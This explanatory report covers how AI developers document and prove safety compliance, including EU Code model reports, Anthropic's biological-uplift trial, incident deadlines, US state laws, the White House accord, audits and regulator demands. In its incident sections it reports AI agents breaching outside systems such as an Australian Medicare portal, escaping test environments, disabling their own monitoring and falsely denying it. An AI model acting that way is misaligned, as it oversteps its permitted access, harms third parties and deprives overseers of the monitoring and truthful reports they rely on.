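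The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs more clarification than the Code's other measures on responsibility. It compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

### The model report

In a model report, the developer applies the framework to one model. Under the Code, the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

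The report must include every test result relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Choosing examples at random makes cherry-picking harder, and the AI Office can ask for more examples. The developer must also describe how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, because a model can fail a test when testers give it poor instructions or too little time.

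A developer should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 more business days, provided it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. It must update the report when something undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

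The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them. A customer such as the vendor will usually have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

### From threshold to conclusion in one report

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers models that newer ones have replaced, but it gives enough figures for a reader to follow, from beginning to end, Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards against helping people acquire biological weapons.

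Anthropic's published framework set the threshold. It required the stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

To test this, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and a second group also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's 63%, so the model multiplied the score by about 2.5. Anthropic considered a factor of five a sign of significant additional risk and a factor of 2.8 or less a sign of much lower risk.

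The result was below both figures, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

| Part of the claim | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The wording, and that Anthropic published it before the release | Whether 2.8 and 5 are the right factors |
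| Test | The reported scores and the description of the groups | The plans, the marking, and whether Anthropic ran other trials |
| Conclusion | That 63 ÷ 25 is about 2.5, and that the precaution fits the result | Whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker |

Readers can also see how uncertain the result was, because Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on each score. Within those margins, the group with the model could have scored anywhere from 1.3 times as high as the group without it (50% against 38%) to 6.3 times as high (76% against 12%). The upper figure is well above the level that Anthropic considered significant. The test could not settle the question by itself, which supports Anthropic's decision to take the precaution. Readers would have good reason to object if a developer used equally uncertain figures to justify weaker safeguards.

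### Tests by outsiders

The Code generally requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test a model before release. A developer can skip this if it has already assessed a model that is at least as risky, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. It must explain the reason in the model report. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. It is debatable whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer meets this definition.

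After release, the developer must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms address a common weakness of private audits, which is that the client decides what others can read.

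Governments also test models. In May 2026 the US government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August it gave companies a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its model had been through government review, but customers could not find out what the review required.

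### What incident reports reveal

Frameworks and model reports contain predictions about how a model and its safeguards will behave. Incident reports show where those predictions failed. The Code sets deadlines that run from the day a developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
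| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report analysing the causes.

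OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are the best public example of what such reports can contain. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later. One involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) noted in August that OpenAI had described how autonomous agents coordinated during that incident.

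In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The EU's deadlines would not necessarily have helped Australia. Under the Code, reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU, so OpenAI could have reported a breach on time without telling the Australian government. The deadline also depends on when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that rarely reads its agents' logs will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that checks them every day.

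Some disclosures concern the safeguards themselves. In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. If a model report relies on monitoring to keep a risk acceptable, an incident like this is a reason to reopen the report, even if nobody was hurt.

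Other developers have had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. Tests meant to show that a model was safe caused these incidents. As with other incident counts, the totals are little help in judging which company is safest.

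### California's and New York's laws

Two American states have turned parts of these practices into law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to hire any.

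SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unfair rejections by a hiring tool would fall outside this definition, even if they affected a million applicants.

A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework much stronger evidence than an ordinary company policy. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a commitment to "conduct testing as appropriate" is harder to enforce than one to "test every model for biological risks before release".

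Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Act binding, Code voluntary | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
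| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A false statement in a public framework could cost a developer more in lawsuits or lost customers than in the state's fine.

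### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The two-page accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports. In December the White House announced the first deadlines:

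| Layer | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| 2. Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| 3. Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
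| 4. Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers resemble the responsibilities in Measure 8.1, so a company that has signed both documents can probably use the same team and committee for each. But the accord is much weaker as evidence, because it creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

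The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define independence or set any qualifications. A company could therefore hire the consultants who designed its controls as its auditors. Desai also warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The signatories could adopt the definition of independence in the EU's Code.

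The deadlines also omit the most important date, which is when the auditor must finish. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that a company only has to hire the auditor by 31 December. The board committee receives the auditor's findings, but none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. By February 2027, outsiders may know only that each company has an auditor and that a committee has met. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the committee will review the company's compliance with the accord, so the company again judges itself.

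Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text does leave them that freedom. The accord could still be useful if the companies publish what their auditors examined, because customers could then compare them.

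### Levels of assurance

An audit could involve a week of reading documents or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time with some access to private information. Higher levels give them deeper access and cover more of the company's practices. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top levels need methods that are not yet ready.

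For the biological weapons trial, a level 1 auditor might read the plans and check a sample of the marks. With more access, she could interview the staff who ran the trial and look for other trials that the report left out. To rule out deception, she would also need proof that the model in the trial was the one the company released.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest developers, which spend billions on computing, but it is more serious for small ones. Delay may matter more than cost, because a developer that releases a new version every few months will not want to wait weeks for each audit. The Code limits delays by letting developers reuse assessments that still apply and do less assessment of models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

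To limit the risk of leaks, the Code lets developers give auditors access on the developers' own premises or hardware, but the auditors then depend on equipment that the developers control. Some findings about weapons should stay secret, but auditors could still publish the scope of their work and their overall conclusion.

The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve quickly. An auditor needs to know how models behave, how attackers work, and how to judge controls and evidence, and few people can do all of this. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which 98% considered independent audits before release technically feasible. Between 62% and 87% agreed that these audits would reduce risk, depending on the risk in question. But technical feasibility doesn't mean there are enough auditors for every major release.

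### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023, before the accord, AI companies made eight other voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept them.

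OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. Some of these companies may have had good security that they did not describe, but an outsider could not tell whether they had kept this commitment.

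In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and letter grades depend heavily on the graders, but the panel worked from published indicators that readers can check.

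OpenAI's 83% and its C+ are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had kept their promises, while the Index graded whether their practices were good enough. Similarly, a company could get full marks for keeping its promise under the accord by hiring an auditor by 31 December, even if that auditor examines very little.

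## What happens when regulators, courts and customers check

Most of a company's compliance evidence stays in its own files until someone asks for it. A regulator can demand it, an opponent can obtain it in a lawsuit, and a customer can make it a condition of buying. These three differ mainly in what they can do to a company that answers late, incompletely or falsely.

| Who asks | What they can ask for | Time to answer | If the answer is missing or false |
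|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whatever it thinks to ask | Set by the customer or the contract | Lost sale, end of the contract, claim for misrepresentation |
| Opponent in a US federal lawsuit | Documents, data and testimony relevant to the case | Usually 30 days for documents | Court sanctions |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers, testimony | Set in the demand | Court order to comply; prosecution for knowingly false statements |
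| European Commission, from a provider of a general-purpose model | The model's documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | Set in the request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU market surveillance authority, about a high-risk system | Technical file and logs; in some cases training data and source code | Set by the authority | Fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for misleading information |

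### Questionnaires and lawsuits

Suppose the employer's contract for the scoring tool comes up for renewal in January 2027, and the employer sends the vendor 40 questions to answer within two weeks. One is "Do you test every release for bias?" The vendor could answer yes, because it ran its career-break test on version 4.3, but the employer wouldn't learn that the test used only online forms and missed the fault in uploaded CVs. The employer would learn more by asking for the last three test reports. The vendor should keep a copy of its answers, because a regulator or a claimant may later compare them with its internal records.

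Suppose an applicant with a career break, rejected in September 2026 while the employer was using version 4.3, sues in a US federal court. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, her lawyers could request the risk register, the test reports, the release log and the messages between the employer and the vendor. The incident log would help her by showing that the tool marked down people like her. It would also help the employer by showing that it suspended the score on the day it opened the log, and that it reread 118 applications.

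Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, even if its normal schedule allows deletion. Otherwise, a vendor that kept its logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum could lose the September data by the following March. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the company destroyed them on purpose, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

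A lawsuit against a vendor can also affect its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, older job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by age. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had enabled certain AI features. Those employers may need to show how their own recruiters used the tool, which they cannot do with the vendor's documents.

Claimants in the EU usually have much weaker rights to an opponent's documents. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job without an interview. It held that EU law did not entitle her to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could count a complete refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. An employer that refuses to explain a score therefore takes a risk, even where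 it has no duty to disclose its documents.

### New York's audit of its own enforcement

An applicant who suspects that an employer has broken New York City's Local Law 144 can complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer in the example could respond quickly because it has a current bias audit, a dated inventory entry and a copy of its notice to candidates. An employer with none of these has faced little risk from enforcement so far.

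In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called them potential because a document missing from a website does not prove a breach, as the Cornell students' study had shown. But the department, unlike the students, can ask employers for their records.

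Complaints did not fill the gap. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, operators misrouted 75% of them, a figure that N'dure also cites in a guide for employers. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants in those cases often do not know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and a system that relies on complaints will tend to miss the employers that disclose least.

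The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and found some of the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. The audit made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting notes that the department committed to adopt most of them. That commitment is weak evidence that enforcement will improve, given how long the city has taken over its AI inventory. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce better information, but it does not by itself require anyone to check employers' websites.

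### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Before then, it relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers voluntarily explained their practices. The office still prefers to start with these dialogues.

Formal requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, concludes that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

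The office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model in use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the office had also contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The missing summaries, which outsiders could see, therefore led the office to request more evidence.

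According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not set the length of the deadline. Lawyers can answer for a company, but the company stays responsible for what they send. Euractiv explains that if the company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request, after which it can fine the company for failing to respond.

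The European Commission soon questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests for information. The Commission asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. To list every breach, a company must search its logs for those that nobody noticed at the time.

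It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This affects how far all the other answers can be trusted, because a developer that cannot follow what its agents do cannot reliably say how often they misbehave.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests, so they may fall outside it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the same doubt among legal experts and says that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. However, the Commission can ask for whatever it needs to assess compliance, and how well a developer contains a model before release is relevant to how well it protects the models already on sale. The disagreement will matter most if the Commission tries to impose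 a fine for the incidents themselves.

If written answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes how:

- The Commission can require access to the source code, the model's weights and the systems that run it, including any level of access that the company's own staff have.
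- It can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing.
- When it appoints outside experts, it considers whether they had a contract with that provider or another one in at least the previous 12 months.

These powers are stronger than those most private auditors get, and the rule on contracts is more specific than anything in the White House accord. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a provisional finding. Before a fine, the company has at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings, and the Commission can ignore late comments. The Commission normally has five years to impose the fine, and it can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

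The weak point is the EU AI Office's capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. In November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the heaviest duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, not just collect them.

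The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider if they believe it has broken its duties. If the provider of the model behind the vendor's chatbot refused to supply the documentation it owes, the vendor could complain and use its unanswered emails as evidence.

### The FTC's demands

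The FTC enforces US consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents (reported by Curi, 2026, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That description comes from one unnamed person, but the FTC has confirmed that it is investigating.

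Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies also received demands to testify.

The mixture of documents makes sense for a deception case. If a company advertised that its agents could not leave a test environment, and its incident reports showed that they had, the two documents together could support a case, though neither would be enough alone. The FTC has not accused either company of such deception. A demand of this kind helps the government gather evidence before it decides whether to sue.

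Any regulator can make the same comparison by reading a vendor's brochure beside its test reports. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, the attorney general can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with the metrics the company used to evaluate it, its known limitations and how it is monitored after release. A company could take most of this information from a good model card.

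### Cases about missing or misleading evidence

Several American settlements show what regulators do when the evidence is absent or does not support a claim:

| Company and authority | Claim or conduct | Alleged problem with the evidence | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest, student lender; Massachusetts attorney general, 2025 | Used an AI model to decide on loans | No test for unequal effects on protected groups | $2.5 million; written policies, fair lending tests, risk assessments, regular reports to the attorney general |
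| IntelliVision, facial recognition; FTC, 2024 | Software had "zero gender or racial bias" | No adequate support for the claim | Reliable tests before any claim about accuracy or bias, with records of the method, results and people in the test images |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text; FTC, 2025 | 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% on general text | Evidence for every claim about effectiveness; yearly compliance reports for four years |
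| Pieces Technologies, hospital software; Texas attorney general, 2024 | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 outputs | Metric was probably inaccurate | Define any such metric and explain how the company calculates it, or have an independent auditor check it |

None of these cases went to trial, so no court tested the allegations.

In the Earnest case, the company's model took into account the average rate at which former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest had not tested for it. Like the employment dates in the scoring tool, the default rate looks relevant to the decision but also tends to separate groups. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. No law required Earnest to publish a bias audit, but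 it settled under ordinary consumer protection and lending law, so a company outside the scope of New York's rule may still be asked for its tests.

IntelliVision told customers that it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the images came from about 100,000 people and that the company had made variants of them. Both numbers could describe the same dataset, but only the smaller one indicates how varied the faces were. Workado built its detector on academic writing but sold it for use on other kinds of text. Marketing staff at either company would have seen the problem if they had read documentation of the dataset.

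The orders require a company to have evidence before it makes a claim, and to keep that evidence. The vendor's results do not support advertising version 5.0 as "free of bias", because its ratio for women is 0.92 and it has no figures for disabled applicants. The vendor could defend the claim "In tests on new applicants, women received high scores at 92% of the rate for men" if it kept the data, the method and the date.

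### When evidence protects a company

Some laws reward a company for good records, though the protection is usually narrower than vendors' marketing suggests.

Texas is the example lawyers mention most in connection with NIST. Its law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback or an internal review. Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework is therefore not enough unless the company also found the violation itself. The attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

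The defence matters less for hiring tools than it appears to. The Texas law bans building or using a system with intent to discriminate, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. The fault in version 4.3 was an accident, so it probably would not break that law. An applicant could still sue under federal law, where the Texas defence does not apply.

California's approach is more useful to an employer that takes testing seriously. The state's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can look at the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

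If the employer in the example had to defend itself in California, its monthly checks and quick response would count in its favour. The narrow scope of the vendor's release test and the lack of any test for age or disability would count against it. Good tests do not guarantee that an employer will win in California.

Colorado shows the risk of building a compliance programme around one state's legal defence. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, focuses on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the NIST defence. A company that adopted the framework only to qualify for that defence has lost the benefit, though its risk register may still help it in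 California.

In the EU, the presumption of conformity is the closest equivalent, and it covers only the requirements in a cited standard. Good conduct can also reduce a fine. Authorities must consider whether the company cooperated, what it did to limit the harm and whether it reported the problem itself. For general-purpose models, the Commission takes commitments under the Code of Practice into account. An incident log is good evidence on all these points if the company recorded each incident promptly, but not if it wrote the log after receiving the Commission's letter.

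### The risk of finding bias

A company that tests for bias may create the best evidence against itself. The rejected applicant's lawyers can read in the employer's own comparison of applicants' scores that the gap in September was 4.6 points. Without that comparison, they would have had to discover the fault in version 4.3 themselves.

This risk may explain why some New York clients paid for an audit and then kept it private. The city's fines do little to offset it. The maximum fine for a year's unaudited use is $546,500, but if a review caught only one breach in 17, the expected fine would be about $32,000, and most employers never face a review.

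Companies often try to reduce the risk by having a lawyer commission the test. In the US, the lawyer's advice is normally confidential, but the underlying facts are not, so the company would still have to produce its applicants' scores if the other side asked. It also usually cannot show the court a favourable test and withhold the rest. A company that has lawyers commission every test may have no test results to show customers.

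Supporters of legal protection for voluntary tests argue that companies will test less without it, and that faults nobody looks for harm more people than faults a company finds and quietly repairs. Since 1996, US lending law has let lenders keep the results of a voluntary self-test out of a discrimination case if they take appropriate steps to correct any likely violation. This privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending testers to pose as borrowers, and not an analysis of existing loan files. A lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence.

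A similar rule for hiring would probably protect the vendor's career-break test, which scored altered copies of old applications. It would not protect the employer's monthly comparison or a New York bias audit, because both use real applicants' records.

Opponents reply that applicants already know far less than the employer does. Someone who received a short rejection email cannot run her own test, so a privilege could hide her only proof. A company might also label routine work a "self-test", or make a token repair and keep the worst results secret. It is also unclear whether a privilege would lead to more testing. Lenders already have one, but the tests it covers are confidential, so it is hard to find out whether they test more because of it.

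The case for protection also depends on how the law treats companies that do not test. In New York an employer can stay silent at little risk, so the fear of creating evidence strongly discourages testing. Under California's rules, a lack of testing can count against an employer. Earnest paid $2.5 million after a state attorney general alleged that it had failed to test. Companies need less encouragement to test when they can be penalised for not doing so. A penalty is therefore a better first remedy than a privilege, because it does not take evidence away from the people a tool has harmed. If lawmakers do add a privilege, the lending model's condition that the company must correct the problem is worth keeping.

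Correcting the problem carries a legal risk in the US. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who had passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The court did not object to employers trying to design a fair test before anyone takes it. Employers therefore have good reason to test a new version of a scoring tool before it scores real applicants, because changing the model at that stage does not take away anyone's result.
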